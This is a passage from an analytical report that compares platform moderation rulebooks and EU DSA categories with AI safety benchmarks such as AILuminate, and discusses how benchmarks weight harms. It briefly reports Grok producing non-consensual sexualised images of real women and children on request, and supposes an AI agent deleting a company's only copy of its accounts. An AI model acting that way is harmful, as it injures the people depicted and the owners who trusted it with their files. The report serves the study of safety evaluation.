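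The edit also left the policy inconsistent. Meta still promises in the rationale to remove "expressions of contempt or disgust", but it deleted the examples of contempt, including "I hate" and "I don't like", from the detailed list. It kept only expressions suggesting that a group makes the speaker sick. The rationale therefore prohibits "I hate Muslims", but the list probably doesn't.

Zuckerberg had a point about the breadth of the old rules, which, read literally, banned saying "I don't like men" or calling a nationality arrogant. Removing such remarks at scale will produce many decisions that users find absurd. FIRE, an American free speech group, welcomed the changes as closely matching its own recommendations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) also responded partly favourably at first. It was encouraged that Meta had acknowledged the mistakes of automated moderation, some of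 which had reportedly censored LGBTQ+ content, and hoped that the lighter restrictions would apply uniformly and not only to contested topics in US politics.

Meta's rules on insults do not protect all groups equally. A user may call gay people mentally ill, but may not say the same of Catholics or Black people. Meta justifies the exception by citing "political and religious discourse about transgenderism and homosexuality". It also widened an exception that lets users call for keeping people out of certain spaces because of their sex or gender. In December 2024 the exception covered membership of health and support groups, and users had to make their intent clear. The new version adds bathrooms, sports and specific schools, and drops the requirement about intent. A general commitment to free expression would explain looser rules on insults for everyone, but not why the largest exceptions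 concern the subjects one side of American politics had been campaigning on.

The timing also suggests that political pressure may have influenced Meta's changes. A few weeks before the announcement, Brendan Carr, the incoming chair of the US communications regulator, sent Meta a letter accusing it of taking part in a "censorship cartel" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Carr warned that the company could face a government review of its moderation. The changes came just before President Trump's second term began (Reuters, *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*). None of this proves that Meta acted because of the letter, and Zuckerberg had given a speech defending free expression five years earlier.

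In April 2025 the Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing its January changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", without publishing any assessment of their effect on human rights. The Board made 17 recommendations, including that Meta assess that effect and report on it. In the same set of rulings, however, a majority of the Board agreed with Meta's decision to leave up two posts that objected to transgender people's use of bathrooms and participation in sport. The Board said that the January changes had not affected the outcome. The old rules therefore already allowed at least some of the debate that Meta said it wanted to free.

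It is difficult to tell how much harm the new wording has done. In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*). Meta denies a related claim, that the changes fuelled antisemitic content (The Jerusalem Post, *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*). At the same time as it changed the wording, Meta began searching less for hateful content itself and relying more on users' reports, so any rise in hateful comments could come from either change.

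Politics influenced the earlier rules too. Zuckerberg complained that outside pressure had made them stricter, and their publication in 2018 was partly a response to scandal. In 2025, though, a few executives could rewrite the definition of hate for users around the world, apparently without the consultation that Bickert had described. Such changes are a problem for anyone who treats a rulebook as the correct answer for AI systems. A benchmark that used Meta's policy to judge answers would have counted an essay calling gay people mentally ill as a violation in December 2024 and as acceptable two months later.

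### A common vocabulary under EU law

Each platform names and divides its policies in its own way, which makes enforcement hard to compare across platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with this by requiring online platforms to describe their decisions in shared terms. When a platform restricts a post or an account, it must give the affected user a statement of reasons, which explains what it decided and why. Platforms also send these statements to the European Commission's public DSA Transparency Database.

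The European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out the form that platforms fill in. Each statement must have one of 16 categories. The Commission lists them alphabetically, but they are easier to follow by subject:

| Subject | Statement categories |
|---|---|
| Speech and public life | Illegal or harmful speech; negative effects on civic discourse or elections |
| Safety and abuse | Violence; cyber violence; cyber violence against women; self-harm; protection of minors; risk for public security; animal welfare |
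| Commerce and rights | Scams and fraud; consumer information infringements; unsafe or prohibited products; intellectual property infringements; data protection and privacy violations |
| Everything else | Other violation of the provider's terms; type of alleged illegal content not specified by the person who reported it |

Platforms can add more specific keywords. Those for fake or deceptive activity include phishing, inauthentic user reviews, and impersonation or account hijacking. Child sexual abuse material that contains a deepfake (realistic synthetic media depicting a person) has a separate keyword. The form also records whether the content was illegal or only against the platform's terms, what action the platform took, and whether automated systems were involved.

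Suppose Meta removes a post in France that reads "No Belgians allowed!" Under Meta's policy, the post is a Tier 2 call for exclusion based on national origin. In the database, Meta would probably record it as incompatible with its terms and put it under "illegal or harmful speech", although the post may well be legal. The keyword for hate speech covers only illegal incitement to violence and hatred, so the keyword "discrimination" might fit better. Another platform could reasonably classify the same post differently.

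The shared vocabulary makes decisions easier to count, but it doesn't make the underlying rules the same. Keywords are optional and platforms classify their own decisions, so a platform that wanted to reveal little could put many decisions under "other violation of the provider's terms".

The Commission has also changed the vocabulary. An older list, used by the trading platform eToro, has 15 categories, including "non-consensual behaviour" and "pornography or sexualised content". The current schema has neither category, but has two for cyber violence. The older list put non-consensual image sharing and image-based sexual abuse under different headings, while the current keywords combine them and add separate versions for cases with female victims. Anyone tracking this abuse over several years first has to match the old terms to the new ones.

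The DSA also requires platforms to publish transparency reports with totals for each reporting period. The reports used to differ in file format, labels and categories. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a standard, machine-readable template that applied from 1 July 2025. Platforms also had to switch to matching categories for the statements in the database on that date, according to the European Commission's *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act*.

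The largest platforms and search engines reported first. Their reports covered the second half of 2025 and were due by the end of February 2026. Smaller platforms' first reports cover all of 2026 and are due by the end of February 2027. Because the reports and the database now use the same categories and keywords, a researcher can check whether the share of scam decisions in a platform's report agrees with the share in its database entries. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents these checks as a main benefit of the alignment. The checks can reveal careless or selective reporting, but not whether the platform was right to remove anything.

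### Rules for AI-generated content

The DSA database lists "synthetic media" as a type of content, like text or video, rather than a category of harm. Many platforms similarly apply their existing rules to a post whether a person or a model made it. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular social media platforms and found that just over two-thirds had explicit rules or measures for AI-generated content. The rest relied on their general rules. The most common measures were requiring users to disclose AI-generated content and moderating any that broke existing rules. Fewer platforms, mainly those for creative work or sharing knowledge, addressed issues such as who owns the content and whether it can earn money.

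Gao and colleagues collected their data between April and June 2025, and platforms have since become stricter. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Meta's latest rule, announced on 2 December 2026. The rule is broader than the previous one, since in April Meta required labels for realistic video and audio but not for images. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* describes automatic labelling from May 2026. *TikTok AI disclosure policy* (Rodrigue, 2026) covers TikTok's rules, and *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule* (Gupta, 2026) covers those of Snapchat and LinkedIn.

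| Platform | What it covers | What the platform does |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Realistic AI images, video and audio | Limits the reach of unlabelled content and stops recommending repeat offenders to new accounts |
| YouTube | Realistic or meaningfully altered content | Adds a label if the creator does not; a label alone does not affect recommendations or earnings |
| TikTok | Realistic AI images, video and audio | Requires a label and may add one itself |
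| Snapchat | Fully AI-generated videos | Excludes them from recommendations in its Spotlight feed |
| LinkedIn | Posts that read as machine-written | Lets users report them as "AI slop" |

The platforms are trying to solve different problems. YouTube and TikTok want viewers to know what they are watching. YouTube gives realistic content a prominent label and puts the disclosure for cartoons and slight edits in the expanded description. Snapchat and LinkedIn also care about quality, and Snapchat can stop recommending a video even if it deceives no one. When Instagram introduced a label for AI-generated personas in May 2026, the label had no effect on reach, but within months Instagram stopped recommending such profiles if they lacked one, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*.

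Meta also has a commercial reason to prefer labels to broader restrictions, because it invests heavily in AI and has built its own chatbot into Facebook and Instagram. Harrison Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce the new rule well, because it has repeatedly failed to remove realistic AI videos of child abuse, which its existing rules already covered.

A case from Scotland exposed several weaknesses in Meta's rules. In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a realistic video, apparently made with AI, in which a Labour councillor seemed to say that refugees were welcome even if they raped women, because white people did that too. The councillor and another person reported it as bullying. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, no human reviewed the post, even after both appealed to Meta. When the Board took up the case, Meta concluded that the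 video broke no rules and did not merit an AI label.

The Board ordered Meta to remove the video in September 2026, but its members disagreed about why it was harmful. The majority applied the hateful conduct policy because they thought the video accused refugees as a whole of sexual crime. Meta had argued that it referred only to some refugees. A minority thought the video targeted the councillor's supposed opinions, not refugees. The bullying policy did not help the councillor, because it gives public figures less protection. If the video had not been hateful, most members would have left it up with a "High Risk AI" label, although one group preferred a milder label and another preferred removal.

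A fake video that gave the councillor an equally damaging but less hateful opinion could therefore have stayed up, because fabrication alone did not require removal. The Board called Meta's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*). It made nine recommendations across this case and a second case about a Muslim campaigner (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). In the councillor's case, the majority wanted Meta to use high-risk labels more widely, slow the spread of deceptive AI content and increase the penalties for accounts that keep sharing it. Meta's December rule partly addresses the last two, but a creator can make a post eligible for recommendation again just by disclosing that AI made it.

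## Which harms appear in one list and not the other

Comparing the two kinds of list in detail requires a crosswalk, a table that matches the categories of one taxonomy to those of another. This one uses AILuminate's 12 categories and the statement categories of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), because each list applies to many companies. It excludes two of the DSA's 16 categories, leaving 14, because those two are catch-alls that would match almost anything.

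### The crosswalk

A match in the table below is full if the DSA list covers essentially all of the harm in AILuminate's definition, partial if it covers only some, and absent if it covers none. The harm has to be the same, but the conduct can differ, so helping a user plan a fraud matches posting a fraudulent advertisement.

| AILuminate category | Closest DSA category | Match | Closest DSA keywords | Match |
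|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | Violence; animal welfare | Full | Incitement to violence, terrorist content, animal harm | Full |
| Sex-related crimes | Cyber violence | Partial | Human trafficking, harassment, non-consensual intimate images | Partial |
| Child sexual exploitation | Protection of minors | Full | Child sexual abuse material, grooming | Full |
| Suicide and self-harm | Self-harm | Full | Suicide, self-mutilation, eating disorders | Full |
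| Indiscriminate weapons | Risk for public security | Partial | None | Absent |
| Intellectual property | Intellectual property infringements | Full | Copyright, patents, trademarks, designs, trade secrets | Full |
| Defamation | Illegal or harmful speech | Full | Defamation | Full |
| Nonviolent crimes | Scams and fraud; unsafe or prohibited products | Partial | Phishing, pyramid schemes, stalking, prohibited products | Partial |
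| Hate | Illegal or harmful speech | Full | Illegal hate speech, discrimination | Partial |
| Privacy | Data protection and privacy violations | Full | Missing processing ground for data, biometric data breach | Partial |
| Specialised advice | Negative effects on civic discourse or elections | Partial | Misinformation, risk for public health | Partial |
| Sexual content | None | Absent | Adult sexual material, nudity | Full |

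Four of the twelve results change when the comparison uses the DSA's keywords instead of its broader categories. A recipe for nerve gas would presumably count as a risk for public security, but none of the keywords in the European Commission's schema mentions weapons. Pornography no longer has its own category but still has its keywords. Hate appears to match fully by category, but the keywords cover only discrimination and illegal incitement, which leaves out remarks that are merely demeaning. Privacy also matches less closely by keyword. If somebody posts a stranger's bank details, the closest keyword is "missing processing ground for data", a data protection law term that few victims would think of.

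Self-harm is the best match. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of it (suicide, self-injury and disordered eating), and the DSA has a keyword for each.

The simplest measure of overlap is the share of one list's entries that have a match in the other. The Commission's list has 69 keywords, or 68 without "not captured by any other keyword".

| Entries compared | Number | Full | Partial | Absent | Share with a full match | Share with any match |
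|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate categories, against DSA categories | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 58% | 92% |
| AILuminate categories, against DSA keywords | 12 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 92% |
| DSA categories, against AILuminate | 14 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 36% | 93% |
| DSA keywords, against AILuminate | 68 | 25 | 25 | 18 | 37% | 74% |

At the level of categories, the two lists seem to leave out almost nothing that the other contains. The only DSA category with no counterpart at all in AILuminate is consumer information. But eight of the 14 match only in part, and the keywords reveal what is missing from them. More than a quarter of the keywords (18 of 68) have no match, and nearly half of those concern commerce:

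| Subject of the keywords | Full | Partial | Absent | Keywords with no match in AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce and fraud | 2 | 4 | 8 | Fake accounts, fake reviews, hidden advertising, missing information about traders, misleading information about goods, misleading information about consumer rights, pricing, goods the platform does not permit |
| Violence and public security | 6 | 3 | 2 | Environmental damage, unlawful sale of animals |
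| Speech and elections | 3 | 3 | 2 | Breaches of national election law, breaches of EU election law |
| Online abuse | 3 | 9 | 0 | None |
| Minors, self-harm and sexual material | 5 | 4 | 2 | Age-specific restrictions, age-specific restrictions concerning minors |
| Intellectual property and data | 6 | 2 | 2 | Data falsification, right to be forgotten |
| Platform requirements | 0 | 0 | 2 | Language, geography |

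These percentages are rough. The 25 partial matches involve judgment, and another reader could reasonably classify several differently. For example, a fake listing is a partial match because some fake listings are scams, which AILuminate covers. The measure also gives every keyword the same weight, so intellectual property counts six times and child sexual abuse material twice. Eight keywords repeat others but apply only to women and girls. Leaving them out changes little, since the share with a full match stays at 37% (22 of 60) and the share with none rises to 30%.

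### Earlier comparisons

Researchers had noticed a similar mismatch before most people had used a chatbot. Nakov, Nayak and colleagues (2021) compared the policies of ten platforms with the research on automatic detection in *Detecting Abusive Language on Online Platforms*. A later version, with Arora as first author, appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2023. The platforms included Facebook, Amazon, the dating app Bumble and the medical forum Patient. The team checked each policy for 19 kinds of rule, including rules on illegal goods, impersonation and human trafficking. Eight of the ten platforms had a rule on spam. Research on abusive language, however, had concentrated on hate speech and a few closely related categories, such as insults, aggression and cyberbullying.

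Nakov and colleagues thought the most important difference was that platforms have to deal with unlawful content. Whether a post is unlawful depends on the country, but the detection models of the time used only the meaning of the words. Nine of the ten researchers worked at CheckStep, which sells moderation software, so they had a commercial interest in pointing out the gap. However, their tables are easy to check against the policies.

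In *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media*, Antypas, Sen and colleagues (2024) still found plenty of datasets for toxic language, while those for drugs, self-harm and spam were scarce, old or built from a handful of keywords. They instead started from the community guidelines of several platforms and collected 8,000 posts from X in six categories. General-purpose models scored 10–15% lower than models trained on these posts. Starting from rulebooks is therefore practical, at least for a classifier, but the annotators agreed so rarely on what counted as hate speech that the team had to merge it with other hostile language.

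The most thorough earlier crosswalk for AI benchmarks is in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The v0.5 benchmark was AILuminate's predecessor and is separate from the later jailbreak benchmark with the same version number. It had 13 hazard categories and tested seven of them, which Vidgen and colleagues matched to 17 other taxonomies, mainly from safety filters and research papers. According to their tables, five of the 17 had a counterpart for all seven hazards, seven lacked one, two lacked two, and three lacked between three and five. Their summary gives the number with all seven as four, which leaves one taxonomy unaccounted for. Six taxonomies had no counterpart for sex-related crimes, the category that includes the abuse of intimate images.

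Vidgen and colleagues matched categories loosely. They counted "toxicity", a score from Google's Perspective tool for rude comments, as a match for child sexual exploitation, and they matched one benchmark's "illegal activities" to five of the seven hazards. They acknowledged that such broad categories make results hard to interpret. The comparison was also mostly one-way. It listed categories that the other taxonomies had and MLCommons lacked, such as profanity and misinformation, for review in the next version. None of the 17 taxonomies was a platform's rulebook, although the team had read more than ten sets of community guidelines while writing its own categories.

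### Harms found mostly in rulebooks

Since the MLCommons team had read those guidelines, it probably knew about most of the harms it left out. Vidgen and colleagues gave priority to hazards involving activity that is illegal almost everywhere or that carries heightened risks for society or individuals, and ordinary spam meets none of these criteria.

Spam can also reasonably be left out of a chatbot test. Antypas and colleagues define it as irrelevant content that nobody asked for, or content that tries to draw people's attention away from the platform. A chatbot's answer is hardly ever unsolicited, because the user has just requested it. Fake accounts and coordinated campaigns don't suit a chatbot test either, because the offence depends on who is behind the posts and how many there are. A moderator can look up when 200 accounts were created and whether they all post the same sentence, but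 an evaluator with one prompt and one answer has no such records to check.

This explanation is weaker for fake reviews. A single prompt is enough to test whether a model will write 50 hotel reviews from guests who never existed. HEx-PHI set a precedent by including spam and disinformation under fraud and deception. An evaluator might count fake reviews under AILuminate's nonviolent crimes, which include fraud and scams, but the definition is unclear on this. The omission matters more now that models are good at this work. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on six-hour workshops with 43 experts on scams, child safety, elections, extremism and harassment. In all five fields, the experts thought that generative AI had increased the scale and speed of attacks.

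False information about elections has become harder to match with platform rules since the benchmark's first version. The 2024 taxonomy had a separate elections category, not yet tested, for factually wrong answers about how to vote. AILuminate moved elections into specialised advice, where a disclaimer is enough. A chatbot now passes if it gives the wrong polling date but tells the user to confirm it with the authorities. A platform that removes false voting information would presumably remove that answer even with the disclaimer.

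AILuminate's omission of bullying looks like an oversight. If a teenager asks a chatbot for a cruel joke about a classmate's weight, the joke isn't a threat, and it probably isn't hate, because weight is not among the sensitive characteristics that Vidgen and colleagues listed. AILuminate covers "psychological abuse" as an example of a nonviolent crime, but one joke is unlikely to be a crime. A single prompt could test for bullying, and HarmBench, an earlier benchmark, had a category for harassment and bullying. The most likely explanation for the omission is that the committee preferred internationally recognised crimes, and most bullying is legal.

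Platforms such as eBay and Amazon have rules on products because they host sales. A chatbot that only talks has no listings, so rules about prices and traders' details would not apply to it. Counterfeits are a less clear case. The 2024 taxonomy listed "fake goods" among nonviolent crimes, but the examples in AILuminate's definition do not include them. A model can help with counterfeits, for example by writing a convincing description of a fake handbag. Developers who let a chatbot recommend products or place orders also face some of a marketplace's problems, which a test of conversation alone would miss.

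Grooming means gaining a child's trust in order to abuse them. The 2024 taxonomy mentioned it explicitly, and helping with it would still violate AILuminate's standard. But Vidgen and colleagues deliberately left out prompts whose danger depends on context. Their example is a user who asks what games 15-year-old boys like, who might be a parent buying a present or an adult looking for a victim. A platform may be able to tell them apart, because it can see that an adult's account has sent the same friendly message to 40 children. Adding a category to the benchmark wouldn't fill this gap, because it results from the benchmark's format.

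Age rules are a different case because the benchmark's designers chose the user, who in the 2024 version was an adult chatting to a general-purpose assistant in English. Vidgen and colleagues said that a good result would not carry over to education, therapy or other specific uses, and that a chatbot for children needs different standards. AILuminate doesn't have a child persona either. Children use general-purpose chatbots, so a test with only adult personas leaves out some real users. ImpactBench's emotional dependence tests now run each scenario for two age groups, 13–17 and 18 or over.

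### Harms found mostly in benchmarks

Weapons of mass harm are the clearest case. Nakov and colleagues looked for 19 kinds of rule, none of them specifically about such weapons. A person who wants to make a nerve agent is unlikely to ask for advice in a Facebook post, and a platform could remove such a post under its rules on terrorism or illegal goods. Moderators decide whether a post should be there, but a chatbot's answer has to be judged by how much closer it brings the user to a weapon, because chatbots can combine scattered facts. Ghosh and colleagues treat an answer as going beyond common knowledge if it assembles available information into a plan of action.

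The difference in how the lists treat hacking help is harder to explain by the type of product. The DSA has keywords for phishing and account hijacking but none for malicious software, although malware was one of the first problems that trust and safety teams handled. People post malicious code and links to it. A platform that removes these posts would have to file the decisions under scams and fraud, or use the "other" keyword and describe them in its own words. The missing keyword looks like an oversight by the Commission, and a fairly harmless one if platforms remove the malware anyway.

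The two lists differ on professional advice because of who gives it. When one forum user tells another which pills to take, readers can see that the adviser is a stranger. Platforms have mostly tolerated this. Of the ten that Nakov and colleagues examined, five had no rule on medical advice, and Twitter's covered only COVID-19. Patient, a medical forum, did have one. A chatbot's advice comes from the product itself, often fluently and in detail, with no other user there to disagree. A rule that suits what a company's own product says might be oppressive if a platform applied it to conversations between its users.

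### Harms that both lists cover poorly

Some people become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, particularly on companion apps such as Replika, which present the chatbot as a friend or partner. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests whether models encourage such one-sided attachments. Several of the studies it reviews found that companion users are lonelier on average and that some become more dependent. Others found benefits, including one in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. The first group of results is hard to interpret because lonely people may be more likely to look for a companion.

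*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examines emotional dependence through users' own experiences. Emotional dependence coincided with a relational harm 25 times, the third-highest count for any behaviour in the study. That count is a little circular, because the harm that most often accompanied emotional dependence was dependency itself, with 11 cases. The other common harm, negative emotions, is more informative. One participant, for example, felt sad about confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else".

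Neither AILuminate nor the DSA has a category for emotional dependence on an AI companion. The DSA's vocabulary describes what a platform removed or restricted, so it doesn't cover a user who talks to a companion for six hours a day without posting anything. AILuminate tests one answer at a time, but dependence develops over many exchanges. *CoMPASS* describes a taxonomy built specifically for companions that also leaves out dependence. It sorted 35,390 excerpts from Replika conversations into six types of harm, including harassment, self-harm and privacy violations.

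A company can harm users by retiring a model or charging more for access to its memory of past conversations, even though no answer or post has broken a rule. Members of a Reddit community for people with AI partners have described grief when a company replaced the model they were attached to. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) found 53 topics in teen-relevant Reddit discussions of companion chatbots, and one of its seven broader themes was dependence on the platform. Consumer protection law may be a better guide to these harms than either list.

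Several benchmarks from 2026 do cover companion use. *CoMPASS* uses multi-turn conversations. The emotional dependence benchmark in Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' collection breaks the problem into behaviours that an evaluator can find in a transcript. A model does well if it encourages healthy coping and is clear about the limits of AI, and badly if it claims to have feelings for the user, belittles the user's other relationships, or encourages a teenager to keep secrets from their parents. These behaviours are only a proxy for dependence, but developers can change them without waiting years for evidence about users.

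The same kind of gap can exist within a fully matched category. Self-harm is the most closely matched category in the crosswalk, but AILuminate's prompts do not cover a person's progression from thinking about suicide to planning it. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) divides this progression into five stages and tests companion apps and general-purpose models in the same conversations, which no earlier benchmark had done. Regulators are also interested in such evidence. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and children in 2025, and the European Commission's research centre began studying young people's chatbot use in July 2026.

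Both lists also cover little of the harm that comes from a model's own actions. Suppose an AI agent has permission to tidy a company's files and deletes the only copy of its accounts. The user asked for nothing harmful, so there was no request to refuse, and no other user broke a platform's rules. Rules on fake accounts might apply if the agent had signed up for a service under an invented name, but the platform would be enforcing them to protect itself, not the agent's owner. AILuminate omits this kind of harm because it covers general-purpose chatbots that produce text. Newer agent benchmarks do test unsafe use of tools, but a buyer who looked only at an AILuminate grade would learn nothing about it.

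### Intimate images

Sexual images of someone who has not consented appear in both lists, but in practice they were still missed under both. The DSA has four keywords for them, including two for deepfakes. The old scheme grouped the images by what they depicted, so it put image-based sexual abuse next to adult sexual material in the pornography category, as the list from eToro (2025) shows. The new scheme improves on this by putting the abuse under cyber violence, together with stalking and harassment, which is closer to what the victim experiences.

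Platforms' own rules were slower to become consistent. In 2021, Nakov and colleagues found explicit rules on "revenge porn" at Facebook, Twitter and Twitch, but none at Google, Apple, Bumble, TikTok or Patient. Some of the companies without explicit rules may have relied on broader bans on nudity or illegal acts, leaving victims to work out which rule applied.

AILuminate includes intimate-image abuse as one of five examples under sex-related crimes, but its wording covers only the non-consensual *sharing* of intimate content. The 2024 version used the broader phrase "intimate-image based abuse". A text benchmark can test, for example, whether a model will explain how to post an ex-girlfriend's photographs without being traced, or draft a message threatening to release them, but not whether it will create the images.

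That limit mattered in the case of Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into the social network X. In late December 2025, users began replying to women's photographs on X and asking Grok to put the women in bikinis or undress them. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly beneath the originals. Some of the pictures showed children. In January 2026, X restricted Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers, then announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations.

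X already had a rule against such pictures in 2021, when it was still Twitter. But a rulebook governs what users post, and platforms usually enforce it afterwards. In this case, the company's own product made the picture and published it within moments of a stranger's request. Refusing the request would have been much more effective than removing the picture later, and benchmarks measure refusal. However, AILuminate tests text, so a model with an excellent grade could still edit a photo to undress someone. MLCommons' later prompts for systems that accept images do not solve this, because reading an image and producing one are separate abilities.

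The omission followed from the benchmark's scope, but MLCommons had known about it for some time. In April 2024, Vidgen and colleagues wrote that they intended to test image generators in future and might then need new categories, such as graphic violence. By early 2026, image tools were a standard feature of popular chatbots, which made it much harder to justify a general safety grade that didn't cover them.

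Legislation has widened the rulebooks' lead over the benchmarks. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. It gave platforms a year to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. A victim can use that process without knowing which company's model produced the image.

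### Why testers avoid child sexual abuse images

Image generators also need testing for child sexual abuse material, but the law makes this difficult. The material was illegal in all but ten countries as of 2023, according to a count that Kelley and colleagues cite, although definitions differ. They use the term for real, photorealistic and non-photorealistic sexual images of anyone under 18. In most areas of safety testing, an evaluator tries to make the model fail and records what it produces. An evaluator who tested an image generator for this material in the same way could commit a serious crime by producing it and another by keeping it, and good intentions are not generally a defence.

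Child sexual exploitation is easier to test in text than in images. US federal law defines child pornography as a visual depiction, which excludes written answers, though obscenity law may still apply to them. Canada's definition includes some written material. AILuminate tests for child sexual exploitation in text and fails any answer that describes the abuse, a stricter standard than the one for violent crimes, which allows description. For the 2024 version, MLCommons took advice from Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn, a child protection organisation. MLCommons published its prompts but not the models' answers, some of which might have helped offenders.

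Although the crosswalk marks this category as a full match, the two sides examine very different things. Platforms deal mainly with images, and find known ones by comparing a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each upload with a shared database. This works well because offenders have tended to circulate the same pictures, an estimated several hundred thousand of them. Platforms and others sent more than 20 million reports to the US clearinghouse for such material in 2024. But a newly generated picture has no hash in the database, and Kelley and colleagues describe the fear that large numbers of unique AI images could overwhelm the system. In 2023 the clearinghouse received a million reports in one day because of a single viral meme, and coped only because software could group the copies.

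Without permission to run the direct test, developers can use indirect ones. They can check whether a model produces adult sexual images, whether it produces realistic children, and whether its filters block requests that combine the two. A model that can produce both may well be able to combine them, so these checks give some warning. But they can't measure how often the filters fail, which is what a benchmark normally reports.

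In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let it authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to test whether models can generate child sexual abuse material. The proposal also covered extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. US federal law had no comparable exemption at the time. Only authorised testers could run a benchmark that relied on the proposed British exemption, and they could publish the violation rate but not the images.

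## How much each harm counts

Two benchmarks could cover exactly the same harms and still rank the same models differently, because one had more prompts about fraud and the other had more about self-harm. A benchmark's overall violation rate, S, is a weighted sum:

S = Σ w_c v_c

In this formula, v_c is the model's violation rate in category c, and w_c is that category's share of the prompts. Suppose a benchmark has 900 prompts about fraud and 100 about self-harm, and a model gives violating answers to 2% of the fraud prompts and 30% of the self-harm prompts. Its overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. If the benchmark had 100 fraud prompts and 900 self-harm prompts, the same model would score 27.2%. The prompt counts therefore determine how much each harm affects the overall rate, even if the designers didn't choose them to reflect how much each harm matters.

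AILuminate's official test has 1,000 prompts in each of its 12 categories, so each category accounts for 8.3% of the weight in the overall violation rate. A response that defames a living person counts as much as one that helps build a nerve agent. A model that complied with every weapons request and refused everything else would have a violation rate of 8.3%.

When categories have equal weights, how much each harm counts depends on how the designers divided the harms. AILuminate puts fraud, theft, drug offences, hacking and threats into one category, so together they count as much as defamation. AIR-Bench 2024 divides some harms very finely, and 145 of its 314 categories concern legal and rights-related risks. If each category had the same number of prompts, that group would make up 46% of the score.

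### Which harms earlier benchmarks favoured

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) works out the implicit weight of each harm in ten earlier datasets. The researchers merged the datasets' categories into a taxonomy of 44 and used GPT-4 to sort the prompts into it. Four of them then examined the prompts that didn't fit and revised the taxonomy until they agreed it needed no more changes.

The datasets had disproportionately many prompts about hacking, fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes, and few about self-harm, crimes involving animals, and the exposure of personal information. Self-harm had roughly a third as many prompts as fraud, though Xie and colleagues give the gap as both "over 3x" and "nearly 3x". A model that failed on self-harm prompts would therefore lose about a third as many points as one that failed at the same rate on fraud prompts. Xie and colleagues argue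 that failures in the categories with few prompts can be just as severe.

Probably nobody chose these weights. Whether a dataset looks balanced depends on whose categories are used to count its prompts. HEx-PHI, one of the ten datasets, had 30 prompts in each of its own categories, so it was balanced by that count.

SORRY-Bench has ten prompts in each of its 44 categories, so self-harm and animal-related crimes each count for 2.3% of the total. Its categories are finer than AILuminate's, but the weights still depend on where the designers drew the boundaries. Ten prompts are also too few to measure rare failures, since a single bad answer raises the category's rate by ten percentage points. Xie and colleagues make a better case for the long list, which is that a company happy for its model to give legal advice can ignore that category and look at the rest. People who use the results can therefore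 choose some of the weights themselves.

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems for detecting harmful content, including dedicated safety filters and general-purpose models. They rejected some existing taxonomies because these had several entries for cyber attacks but only one for assault, drug offences and harassment combined. They objected to the category lists, not the number of prompts, but a benchmark with the same number of prompts for each entry in such a list would give cyber attacks more weight than the other three harms combined.

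BELLS-O has 11 harm categories with 100 prompts each. Three of them (mass-harm weapons, cyber offences and harmful manipulation) come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so regulators' view of systemic risk determines 27% of the weight. That is a reasonable basis for a test that companies may use to show compliance. Waibl and colleagues left hate speech out of their second dataset, which tests filters on models' answers, because most of the hate prompts were statements and the models added little to them. The weight of hate speech therefore falls from 9.1% to zero for a practical reason that has little to do with harm.

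### How platforms measure exposure

Platforms can avoid choosing weights by reporting each policy separately. Their main measure of exposure is prevalence, the share of all content views that went to rule-breaking content. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest calculates it each day for a given policy:

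θ = Σ C_j Y_j / Σ C_j

C_j is the number of views that item j received that day, and Y_j is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 otherwise. If a platform has a million views in a day and 5,000 of them go to one rule-breaking picture, prevalence is 0.5%. Another thousand rule-breaking pictures that nobody saw would leave it unchanged.

Pinterest can't label every item, and a simple random sample would contain very few violations. It deals with this in four steps:

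1. Its enforcement models give each item a risk score, s_j.
2. It gives the item a sampling weight, w_j = C_j^ν (s_j^γ + ε), and draws items with probability p_j in proportion to that weight. The exponents ν and γ control how much views and risk matter, and the small constant ε keeps low-risk items in the draw.
3. A language model labels each sampled item using the text of the policy, and people check some of the labels.
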